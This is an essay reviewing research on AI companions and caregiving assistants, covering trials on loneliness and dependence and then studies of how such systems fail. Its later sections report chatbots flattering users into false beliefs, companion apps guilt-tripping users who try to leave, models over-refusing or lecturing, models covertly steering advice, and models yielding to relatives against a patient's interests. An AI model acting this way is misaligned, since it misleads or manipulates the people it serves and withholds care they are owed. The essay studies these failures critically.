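Several experiments have found that AI eases loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) compared talking to an AI companion with other ways of spending time. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, while YouTube, video games and social media did little. De Freitas concludes that even brief conversations with a machine can bring relief. The experiment is evidence that talking to the companion caused people to feel less lonely soon afterwards.

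Longer trials have had good results too. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app called Flourish on 486 students for six weeks. Students with the app became less lonely than students on a waiting list and better maintained their calm, positive moods. They used it about 3.5 days a week, although the study required only two. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes another study, in which loneliness fell more among students who talked to Replika than among students who received standard psychological support. The Replika users also became less socially anxious, and social anxiety can keep people from making friends.

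It is easy to show a benefit over a waiting list, because the people on it receive nothing and know it. But a waiting list is the relevant comparison for someone who has no other help.

In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults with AI partners described being comforted before an exam and after falling out with a close friend. Some who were in therapy used the companion between sessions, and one woman said its support helped her keep taking her medication. These accounts can't show what would have happened without the companions, but they describe benefits that a loneliness questionnaire would miss.

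Whether the benefits last is less clear. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of the trials followed participants for eight weeks or less, so the long-term result may be due as much to a lack of data as to a fading effect.

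### Studies that found harm or no effect

In the largest trial of 2026, however, people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone, though they rated the conversations as pleasant. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample size as 12,365, with half in each group.

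Fréget and colleagues assigned people at random and registered their plan in advance, so their trial is good evidence that the instruction to talk to AI caused the decline. The decline may have been small, though, since a trial of this size can detect very small differences. Participants also knew which group they were in, and being asked to discuss their personal lives every day might lower some people's spirits whether they talked to an AI or a person.

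Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely by about 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

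This result is surprising because 84 percent of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. Using an assistant may therefore reduce a person's contact with others even if they never confide in it. For example, when Ruth's assistant reorders her tablets, she misses a chat with the pharmacist.

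The trial has weaknesses. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, so the groups may have become less alike. A reanalysis that allowed for dropout gave similar estimates. The two-week group could also earn $80 for abstaining, while the one-day group could earn less than $6. Participants who abstained for two weeks may also have wanted to believe that it helped them.

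UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-term university students to text another student, text a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. The chatbot did reduce negative mood, according to UBC News, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li suggests that people also need to give support, which a chatbot has no use for. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* notes that the student pairs met in person before they began texting, which may have helped them. Few of the students were severely lonely, so someone like Daniel might have responded differently.

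In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to talk to an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. They found that the companion had no overall effect, good or bad, on participants' social lives.

These trials seem to contradict one another, but they made different comparisons.

| Trial | People and length | AI compared with | Result for loneliness or social life |
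|---|---|---|---|
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | 486, six weeks | A waiting list | Less lonely with AI |
| UBC Psychology | 296, two weeks | A journal, or texting a fellow student | AI no better than the journal; only texting a student helped |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, three weeks | Word games | No overall effect |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Colder versions of the same AI | No detectable effect |
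| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365, four weeks | Life as usual | Lonelier with AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | Going without AI | Less lonely without AI |

AI looks best when studies compare it with nothing or a dull pastime, and worst when they compare it with ordinary life or another person. Both results could be true for Daniel. At two in the morning, the app is probably better for him than lying awake, but a month of nightly conversations may replace evenings he would have spent with colleagues. Choice may also matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) argues that people get more from AI support when they have chosen it themselves, whereas Fréget and colleagues' participants were following instructions.

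### A year with a companion

The longest studies are surveys. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. They also tended to use it more for companionship and tell it more about themselves, even after accounting for how much they had done both at the start.

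Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. These associations were small. A one-standard-deviation increase in intensity of use was associated with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in time spent with people and, through that, a fall of about 0.02 in well-being. Use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being at the second.

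Zhang and colleagues describe this as evidence that companions displace human contact, but the order of events is uncertain. They measured time with other people only at the second survey, together with current use and well-being. A user whose friends had moved away in the spring might well have had less company, lower spirits and more conversations with Character.AI by the summer.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed over 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to 404 Media, they surveyed participants every quarter and found that those who reported more chatbot use also reported more loneliness. PsyPost notes that the study was observational and relied on self-reports. The title allows for influence in both directions, which would be dangerous if lonely people turned to chatbots that then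 made them lonelier.

### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues looked at whether people came to want conversations with AI more while enjoying them less, which is an early sign of unhealthy dependence. They altered the internal activity of an open language model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Because the versions differed only in warmth, the trial can show the effects of warmth.

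At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Yet people with warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. These effects were greatest at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put some people off.

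About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed emotional subjects, they estimate one extra person for every 11. The pattern is only a warning sign, because it rests on small changes in weekly ratings over one month.

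Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who talked about their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group who had only one conversation, the people who discussed politics had improved and those who discussed their feelings had stayed about the same. That comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that the difference arose more because the emotional conversations failed to help than because they did harm.

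### Attachment, dependence and addiction

In a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo argues that the evidence does not support calling users "attached" or "addicted", as both newspapers and researchers do. The team examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and checked what each had measured against strict psychological definitions. Dolan (2026) summarises the review in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*.

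In psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to in distress, misses when apart, and uses as a secure base from which to explore the world. A small child does all four with a parent. Daniel may well do the first three with his companion. It is much less certain that the companion gives him the confidence to go to a party where he knows nobody, and we couldn't tell from how much he likes or uses the app.

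Addiction also requires that a person lose control over the habit, let it crowd out other parts of life or continue despite real harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every evening is not necessarily addicted. The review concludes that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, and that their involvement varies widely rather than always progressing from affection to disorder.

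Some trial evidence suggests that attachment to AI differs from addiction. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the highest dose of warmth produced less attachment than a moderate one, whereas higher doses of an addictive drug typically deepen dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that in the follow-up to Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the word games proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

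The review is a useful correction to loose language, but its failure to show attachment or addiction does not rule them out. It also covered only twelve studies, two of which had not been peer reviewed, and its search included work only up to 2025. The team had lost the records of its original database search and had to reconstruct the set of studies.

The dispute matters to clinicians, who need to know what they are treating, but it matters less for judging whether a provider has power over a user. Daniel could be dependent in Emerson's sense without meeting the criteria for any disorder.

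### Frail and older people

Most participants in these trials were students or adults in their thirties and forties who could have managed without AI. Their results may not apply to people who can't avoid depending on it. Osmonbekov writes that a pilot programme in New York gave nearly 1,000 older adults a chatbot to talk to and reported a fall in loneliness. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told *Fortune* that such systems can't replace human relationships, "but it's not nothing."

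That seems a fair judgement of the pilot. Crediting the chatbot with the fall in loneliness would require a comparison with similar people who didn't have it, because people often join a programme when they are at their loneliest and would have felt somewhat better anyway. In Fang and colleagues' trial, older participants tended to become more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, but this was an exploratory finding in a group with an average age of 40, so it is weak evidence about someone of 78.

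A good trial for people like Ruth would have to measure missed doses, falls and nights in hospital as well as loneliness. It would also record how often relatives visit, since an assistant might isolate Ruth by changing her daughter's behaviour rather than Ruth's. If the daughter knows that the assistant is managing Ruth's tablets, she may stop coming on Sundays, and a questionnaire about Ruth's use of the assistant would not detect that.

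Dementia makes measurement harder still. A person with advanced dementia can't complete a loneliness scale or reliably say whether a robot's company was welcome, so researchers must rely on what they and the carers observe. A patient who becomes calmer may be content or just less responsive. Researchers also couldn't copy Zhao and colleagues' method of switching off an assistant for two weeks if that assistant was the only thing reminding someone to take heart medication.

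### When the AI changes or disappears

Replika's users complained bitterly when Luka changed their companions in 2023, but complaints come from the most upset users and don't show how a typical user reacted. In November 2024, Phang and colleagues surveyed a wider group of 4,076 ChatGPT users. OpenAI had not yet withdrawn GPT-4o, the model used in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Heavy users of the voice mode reported slightly more distress than others at changes in the model's voice or personality. The respondents chose to answer a pop-up, and they described their feelings about change in general rather than about a particular loss.

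Kirk and colleagues came closer to observing how people react to losing an AI. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access to it. They were also about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in another study who had talked to the AI only once, though people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. With most versions of the AI, no more than 3.5 percent of people felt worse after the goodbye, but 16 percent did with the coldest version.

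Zhao and colleagues' participants were, if anything, better off without AI. But they had agreed to the break, the researchers were paying them, and they knew when it would end. Most had temporarily lost a tool rather than a confidant, so their experience was not much like bereavement.

Some people have much more to lose when a chatbot changes or disappears. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions in which users turned to chatbots when the support around them fell short, and some came to depend on that access to cope with isolation. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers randomly select such people to lose a companion. The best evidence would come from changes companies make anyway, if researchers had measured users' well-being beforehand and could compare them with users of an unchanged app.

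### Who seems most at risk

Researchers worry most about isolated people who want emotional support. Users with small social networks who seek such support from AI companions report lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). In a survey of young people published by France's data protection authority, CNIL (2026), the most anxious said they talked about their problems more easily with AI than with people close to them or with professionals. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who trusted the chatbot more, or had used companion apps before, ended up more emotionally dependent.

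These findings are all correlational, and not all of them suggest that people who depend on AI are socially isolated. The French research centre Crédoc found that people who use AI as a psychological support, friend or romantic partner have more active social lives than average, yet still feel lonely. The number of friends someone has may therefore be a poor guide to their risk. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, how long people had held a ChatGPT account predicted how much they gained from giving up AI, but how many minutes they spent on it each day did not. One explanation is that people gradually build their routines around AI, so long-term users have more to rebuild.

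### What short trials cannot show

In the four-week trial reported in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to an AI model and volunteered more about themselves as the sessions went on, although the study couldn't establish whether one caused the other. A trial that short can't show whether such trends level off or continue for years. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists dropout as a difficulty of longer trials, along with people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is recording them.

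Following people after the AI is taken away is just as important as running a long study. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) describes an unusually long design, in which people exercised with the support of AI agents for six months and researchers then followed them for three months without it. The researchers wanted the study to outlast the novelty of a new product. They also wanted to check for a known danger of persuasive technology, that people can lose their own motivation and do less once the prompting stops. An assistant that reminds Ruth to do her balance exercises could have that effect.

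Trials of this size are unlikely to detect rare disasters. If a system seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people would most likely record no such case. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are studying court documents, partly for this reason and partly because conversations with chatbots are private and outsiders can seldom obtain them. Researchers can learn from court cases how a relationship can go badly wrong, but not how often that happens.

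Trials also leave out much of what could make a caregiver design unstable. Fang and Kirk and their colleagues set the AI's manner at the start and kept it the same for a month. During that time, nobody raised the price, took a commission on participants' shopping or replaced the model. Ruth's provider could do all three within a year.

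## How AI caregivers go wrong

Ruth's assistant could fail her even if its provider never raised the price or replaced the model. It might agree with her when she is wrong, or follow her daughter's wishes without asking about hers. Most of the evidence of these failures comes from general chatbots and companion apps rather than complete caregiving systems.

### Giving people what they want now

In conversation, catering to someone's immediate wishes usually means sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes the answer less accurate or goes against the user's interests. A sycophantic assistant changes its answer to suit what the user hopes to hear, although the facts are the same. For example, if Ruth asks why she feels dizzy, it may suggest ringing the doctor about her water tablet, but if she says it must be the heat, it agrees.

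Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this and related problems in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, and used AI models to classify the conversations. They rated each one for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

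- *Reality distortion*: the user may come to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms that strangers are following them.
- *Value judgment distortion*: the user hands over a moral judgment, such as whether a partner is a bad person, and may adopt Claude's values in place of their own.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over a decision or act that ought to express their values, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote.

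Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in more than one in 10,000. But the rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the distortions, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. Many of an AI caregiver's conversations would be about personal subjects, so the overall rates probably understate its risk.

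When Claude distorted reality, it usually did so by agreeing too strongly with what the user already believed, sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED", and seldom by inventing things. The user then built on the answer. A smaller number of conversations showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent they had acted against their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and soon regretted it. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it. The classifier was also imperfect. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

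In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on the advice and come to regret it, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, so the comparison doesn't prove that users preferred the worse one.

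Companies often train chatbots on this kind of approval. People compare pairs of answers, a "preference model" learns to predict which they will choose, and the company trains the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), this makes a chatbot more sycophantic if sycophantic answers make up a larger share of the high-scoring answers than of all the answers it would have given before this training. Suppose that, before this training, an assistant would give Ruth 100 different answers about Martin, the suspected fraudster, and 20 of them would flatter her hopes. If five of the ten highest-scoring answers are flattering, training towards those ten raises the rate of flattery from 20 percent to about 50 percent. If only one is, the rate falls to about 10 percent. Even a slight bias among the raters can therefore have a large effect,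 because the training favours the highest-scoring answers.

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model of the sort Anthropic uses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from a chatbot and generated 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers the preference model favoured barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. In this test, a preference model meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers therefore did little to remove the problem, though the result doesn't show that training on approval caused it in Claude.

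Dropping approval from training might not be enough either. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a company wants its system to look reliable and users check mainly the answers that surprise them. Users are less likely to check an answer close to their own view, so the system does better by shifting its answers towards that view, even though nobody rewards agreement. Ruth would probably show her daughter a warning that Martin is a fraud, but she would have no reason to check a reassurance. The result is theoretical and assumes users are unsure how reliable the system is.

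### Losing skill and concern

A system that does whatever people ask may also leave them less able to do things themselves. Enfeeblement is the loss of human skill, initiative or concern that results when machines do what people used to do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in *Human Compatible* (2019) that people could gradually lose the knowledge they need to maintain their civilisation. They would become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a phrase that Rousse quotes.

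Rousse argues that people could lose the capacity to care as well as knowledge. By caring, he means having things matter to you and getting involved accordingly. This doesn't require kindness, since, as he points out, drug cartels care about their business too. He divides caring into four skills that people have to keep practising. Receptivity is being struck by something you weren't looking for, as Daniel might be by a choir rehearsing in a church he walks past. Articulation is finding words for a vague concern. Commitment under uncertainty is taking a personal risk on something that may not work out, such as inviting a colleague to dinner. Coordination is making requests and promises, keeping those promises, and putting things right when they go wrong.

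Daniel's companion could take over all of this. It could fill the hour when he would have gone for a walk, draft his messages, advise him against accepting the invitation and send his apologies for him. Each favour would be small, and he might be glad of it, but Rousse argues that it would also leave him with one less chance to practise.

Rousse offers an argument rather than data, and an obvious objection is that people with secretaries and housekeepers haven't stopped caring about things, and many have used the spare time to care about more. This objection is persuasive for chores, but less so for deciding what to say to a friend, which even the well-off have mostly had to do for themselves. Sharma and colleagues draw a similar line. They think someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered, because the lost skill played no part in seeing the world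 accurately or acting on their own values.

Their conversations contain warning signs of the more serious loss. Some users spent 50 to 100 exchanges or more asking Claude what to say to a romantic interest, sending its wording almost unchanged and coming straight back for the next line. Others asked whether to shower or eat first. We can't tell from a single conversation whether these people used to manage alone, and somebody with severe depression may find such decisions impossible with or without AI. The sign to look for in Daniel is that he starts asking about things he used to do without thinking.

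### Making it hard to leave

A caregiver that gains from being needed has a reason to stay needed. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, all of which tend to grow with use, so a company can earn more by keeping users in the conversation when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in between 12 and 23 percent of conversations on three chat systems, and that the share was higher in longer conversations.

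They then audited six popular companion apps. A language model played the user in 200 chats on each app, and said it was leaving after four exchanges. On five of the apps, an average of 37 percent of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. Most often, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. Some companions implied that they would suffer, or hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie. Others described physically holding the user back.

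The sixth app was Flourish, the well-being app whose student users became less lonely in a trial, and none of its replies were manipulative. Its owner is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. This is consistent with the idea that the tactics follow from the business model, but one app is weak evidence. The audit also cannot show that anyone at the other companies designed the tactics. A character based on a language model may have learned to plead from romantic fiction, and a company that profits from the pleading has little reason to remove it.

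The tactics work, at least briefly. De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then randomly assigned the companion's reply. People who received an ordinary farewell stayed for 16 seconds after that, on average. Those whose companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Those whose companion claimed to exist solely for them stayed for 42 seconds.

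Curiosity explained much of the extra time when the companion was holding something back, and anger explained some of the extra messages. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user said again that they wanted to leave, often politely. One person, whose companion said it feared being left alone, assured it that it had been "more than enough".

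Staying an extra minute does not amount to dependence, and these people had only just met the companion. Guilt had no detectable effect on them, but it might well affect Daniel, who has talked to his companion for a year. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, which suggests some limit on what companies can gain. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effect of this kind. A company that learned from such results might drop those messages and keep subtler tactics, which Daniel would be less likely to notice. He could still compare how his companion treats him when he is leaving with how it treats him at other times.

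### Crowding out other people

A system can displace other people simply by being convenient. Regular ChatGPT users who gave it up, for example, began asking relatives for recipes instead. A system can also displace people through what it tells a user about their friends and family. When Daniel describes a quarrel with a colleague, the companion has only his side of the story. If it tends to agree with him, it will probably conclude that the colleague was at fault.

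Other people's thoughts and motives were the most common subject of reality distortion in the Claude conversations. Over dozens or hundreds of exchanges, Claude sometimes labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Some users ended relationships because of what Claude said. A few of those partners may have been abusive, but Claude gave confident verdicts even though neither it nor the researchers could check.

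*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites research by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair conflicts and more dependent on AI advice. If this is right, displacement could reinforce itself. For example, if Daniel falls out with a colleague and his AI companion takes his side, he may not apologise, and he would then have one fewer person to talk to the next time.

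Users often play a part when an AI replaces their other support. Among conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter involved people whose other support had collapsed or who had rejected it, and most of the rest involved people whose support left gaps. Some dismissed therapy or their families as useless, and some avoided other help even though Claude had recommended it. A system can therefore encourage users to turn to other people and still replace them. Whether a user keeps mentioning, from month to month, that they have seen the same friends and relatives is a better guide than the system's advice.

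### Protecting too much

An assistant that never indulged Ruth could still fail her by being too cautious. It might refuse to explain how two of her medicines interact, or answer a question about stairlifts with a lecture on falls. The likely cause is a protective rule that the system applies without weighing what is at stake, even when the risk is small. Providers have a reason to tolerate this, because a harmful answer may lead to a lawsuit, while people who go without a useful answer seldom know what they missed.

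OpenAI conceded in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its announcement of a new ChatGPT model, that the previous model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely. It also said the old model could sound preachy and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions, and cited phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." When asked for help with the flight of an arrow over a long distance, the old model began with a long account of what it couldn't help with. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened.

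*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would attend to a person or animal in little danger before an object that was about to be damaged. It used 285 short scenes, including one in which a healthy girl plays in ankle-deep water beside an expensive camera that has fallen in. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to attend to the girl first. Across all the scenes, it put the person or animal first in 31 percent of its answers, while four human raters never did.

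Mistakes about risk were only part of the cause. On eight scenes chosen because models did especially badly on them, one version of the model Qwen ranked the risks correctly every time but still put the person or animal first in 58 percent of cases. When a model's reasoning included an added general rule that people or animals come before property, the rate rose by 19 to 38 percentage points. Models already had the habit before any safety training. Afterward, they made much the same choices but justified them more often with general principles.

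These scenes differ from Ruth's situation. Most involve animals, and excessive caution results in a wet camera, whereas Ruth would lose more if her assistant talked her out of every walk. The human raters' perfect record is also less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues had screened the scenes partly by whether reviewers would save the object first. Still, the effect of the added rule suggests that telling an AI caregiver to put safety first may make it too cautious.

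Language models may also give less help to the people who need it most. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) cites research in which models gave users presenting as patients or carers 17 percent more supportive language than they gave practitioners, but 19 percent less specific knowledge. Someone who asks about a dose and receives sympathy may not realise that the model would have told a nurse more.

An overprotective assistant can also deceive the user, for example by falsely saying the bank's system is down to stop a payment. There is less evidence about this. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions. This isn't quite lying for someone's own good, since an opinion may have nothing to do with the user's welfare. But a system that can covertly steer advice could do the same to keep Ruth away from Martin, and she would have trouble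 detecting it.

### Why fixing one failure can cause the other

Catering gives too much weight to what people say and overprotection gives too little, so adjusting that weight to correct one risks producing the other. Suppose Ruth's provider trains the assistant to stand firm when she contradicts it. One morning she correctly tells it that her doctor halved a dose last week. The assistant treats this as pressure it should resist and keeps reminding her to take the old dose.

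In experiments on factual questions, less sycophantic models have also tended to resist valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a simulated user suggest the right answer. Models that had simply been trained on examples of resisting users accepted the correction only 27 to 47 percent of the time. Those models were small and are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared leading commercial models with open ones, with and without instructions against sycophancy, and found that the less sycophantic ones also tended to be less willing to revise an answer when given good information.

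Making an AI caregiver less likely to give in to unsupported pressure may also make it less likely to accept genuine evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that the two behaviors rely on overlapping parts of a model, so reducing one often reduced the other. The overlap varied between models and tasks, and trying to steer the behaviors separately brought only modest gains.

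The trade-off doesn't seem inevitable, however. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the two behaviors rose and fell together when a model had to cut its reasoning short. When it could finish reasoning, they no longer did, and correcting real mistakes became the larger effect. This suggests that some of the apparent trade-off comes from tests that force short replies. It may also matter for products, since a voice assistant that must answer Ruth at once has less time to work out whether she is right.

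Stubbornness about quiz questions differs from overprotectiveness, but similar trade-offs appear when models give personal advice. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* trained models to stop automatically siding with people who described their quarrels. It reported both over-criticism and sycophancy, because an improvement in one could hide a decline in the other.

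The correction can also go too far. OpenAI made its model less preachy in response to user feedback, which can also reward flattery. Its announcement compared the old and new models' answers to someone who asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. The old answer began by assuring the person that they weren't broken, and OpenAI praised the new one for leaving this out. But the new answer also said that dating there is "harder for high-quality people" and that the person might not be the problem. This is a single example, but OpenAI chose it to show the improvement.

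Pressure from users is likely to push an AI caregiver towards catering. *Adaptive Capitulation* notes that people disengage from overly restrictive systems or find ways around them. If Ruth's assistant fusses too much, she may switch to one that doesn't, and her provider will see that it has lost a customer. But if the assistant indulges her too much, the provider may see no sign of trouble until she is in hospital.

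### Serving the wrong person

Unlike in the cases so far, the person talking to the AI is often not the one who needs care. Ruth's daughter, for example, might ask the assistant whether her mother needs a walking frame, hoping the answer is no. A system that has learned to satisfy its user may then say no even if Ruth, who isn't in the conversation, needs the frame.

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces CareDistance, a benchmark that tests for this with 450 cases drawn from clinical guidance, split equally among older people, children and animals. The AI plays a doctor or vet, and another model plays the adult child, parent or owner who asks for advice. In some conversations the relative or owner expresses no preference. In others they keep asking, over five turns, for a particular option that is worse for the patient. The patient's medical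 facts stay the same throughout, so any extra failures come from the request. A third model judges whether the advice is appropriate.

| Model | Appropriate first answer | Then went wrong within five turns, no preference | Went wrong within five turns, user wanted the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 4% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 4% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88% | 28% | 38% |
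| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 16% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 19% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74% | 41% | 75% |

The two right-hand columns cover only cases where the model gave appropriate advice when the user first asked without stating a preference. Every model gave in more often when the user wanted the worse option, and according to the judge, most of these failures could cause moderate or severe harm. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 offered a parent an unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while repeating its medical objections. Models were especially likely to give in when users said that proper care would be hard to manage, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 65 percent of those cases.

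The models also behaved much the same whoever was asking. In 112 of the cases about older people, Mishra and colleagues had either the patient or the patient's adult child ask for the worse option. The request raised the failure rate by 35 percentage points when the patient made it and by 33 when the child did, a difference well within chance. The two requests are morally different, though. If Ruth decides against a walking frame after hearing the risks, the assistant may have to respect that, but her daughter has no similar right to choose the risk for her.

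An adviser that kept Ruth in mind would at least ask what she wanted. When an adult child pressed for the worse option, the models asked about the patient's wishes, or recommended finding them out, in only 13 percent of the answers in which they first went wrong. Even the models that held firm to the end asked or recommended this in only 18 percent of their final answers. Explicitly instructing the models to put the patient first reduced failures in the cases with an adult child from 57 to 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40 to 32 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

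The conversations are simulations, and real relatives may give up sooner than a model instructed to persist. The AI judge may also have exaggerated the effect. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. On the matched ones, one trainee found that a preference for worse care raised the failure rate by 20 percentage points and the other found 17, where the judge had found 47. Both trainees' increases are still large.

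### Decline over long relationships

Ruth may use her assistant for years, but most tests last a few exchanges. Madad, who works at the caregiving company GiveCare, designed InvisibleBench to examine longer relationships. It consists of 17 scripted scenarios, mostly about people who look after a relative and turn to an AI for support. Five scenarios last 3 to 5 turns, nine last 8 to 12, and three last 20 or more, with imaginary gaps of weeks or months between sessions. A model fails a scenario outright if it misses an explicit sign of crisis, gives medical advice or encourages the user to depend on it.

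Madad describes a gradual drift he calls "boundary creep". A model's replies start with general remarks about stress, suggest around the tenth turn that the user's symptoms sound like depression, and by the fifteenth recommend a type of medicine. In the longest conversations, models also began to use language that fostered dependence, and missed veiled signs of crisis that they seemed to have become less sensitive to. All four models scored between 85 and 92 percent for memory, so forgetting wasn't the main problem.

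Their scores for recognising and handling a crisis were much worse, ranging from 12 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 45 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average they detected 37 percent of direct statements, such as a wish to die, and 14 percent of indirect ones, such as a mention of stockpiling pills. If Ruth said she was tired of being a burden, a system like these would probably continue the conversation.

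The benchmark is weak evidence of decline, though. It tested four models, none of them recent, only once on each scenario, and a single AI model did the scoring without any human check. The findings on how failures change with length come from only 15 preliminary runs. The long scenarios also have different storylines from the short ones, so they may be harder for reasons unrelated to length. The rule on medical advice is so strict that even suggesting someone ask for a referral to a specialist counts as a violation, so a company that trained its system to pass could easily make it overprotective.

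CareDistance provides better evidence that good advice can deteriorate during a conversation, because it follows the same case from turn to turn. Even when nobody pressed for anything, 4 to 41 percent of the cases that a model first answered well went wrong within five turns. Some of these failures would occur even if the model never got worse, because each extra answer is another chance to make a mistake. In real conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that reality distortion usually escalated as users added to what Claude had confirmed, while the other two kinds mostly stayed level. They studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone from one week to the next.

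A more direct test would be to send a system the same message on the first day and again after six months of conversation. If the assistant urges Ruth to see a doctor about her dizziness in January but reassures her in July because she has complained of it so often, the relationship has made its advice worse.

### Which failures are special to caregivers

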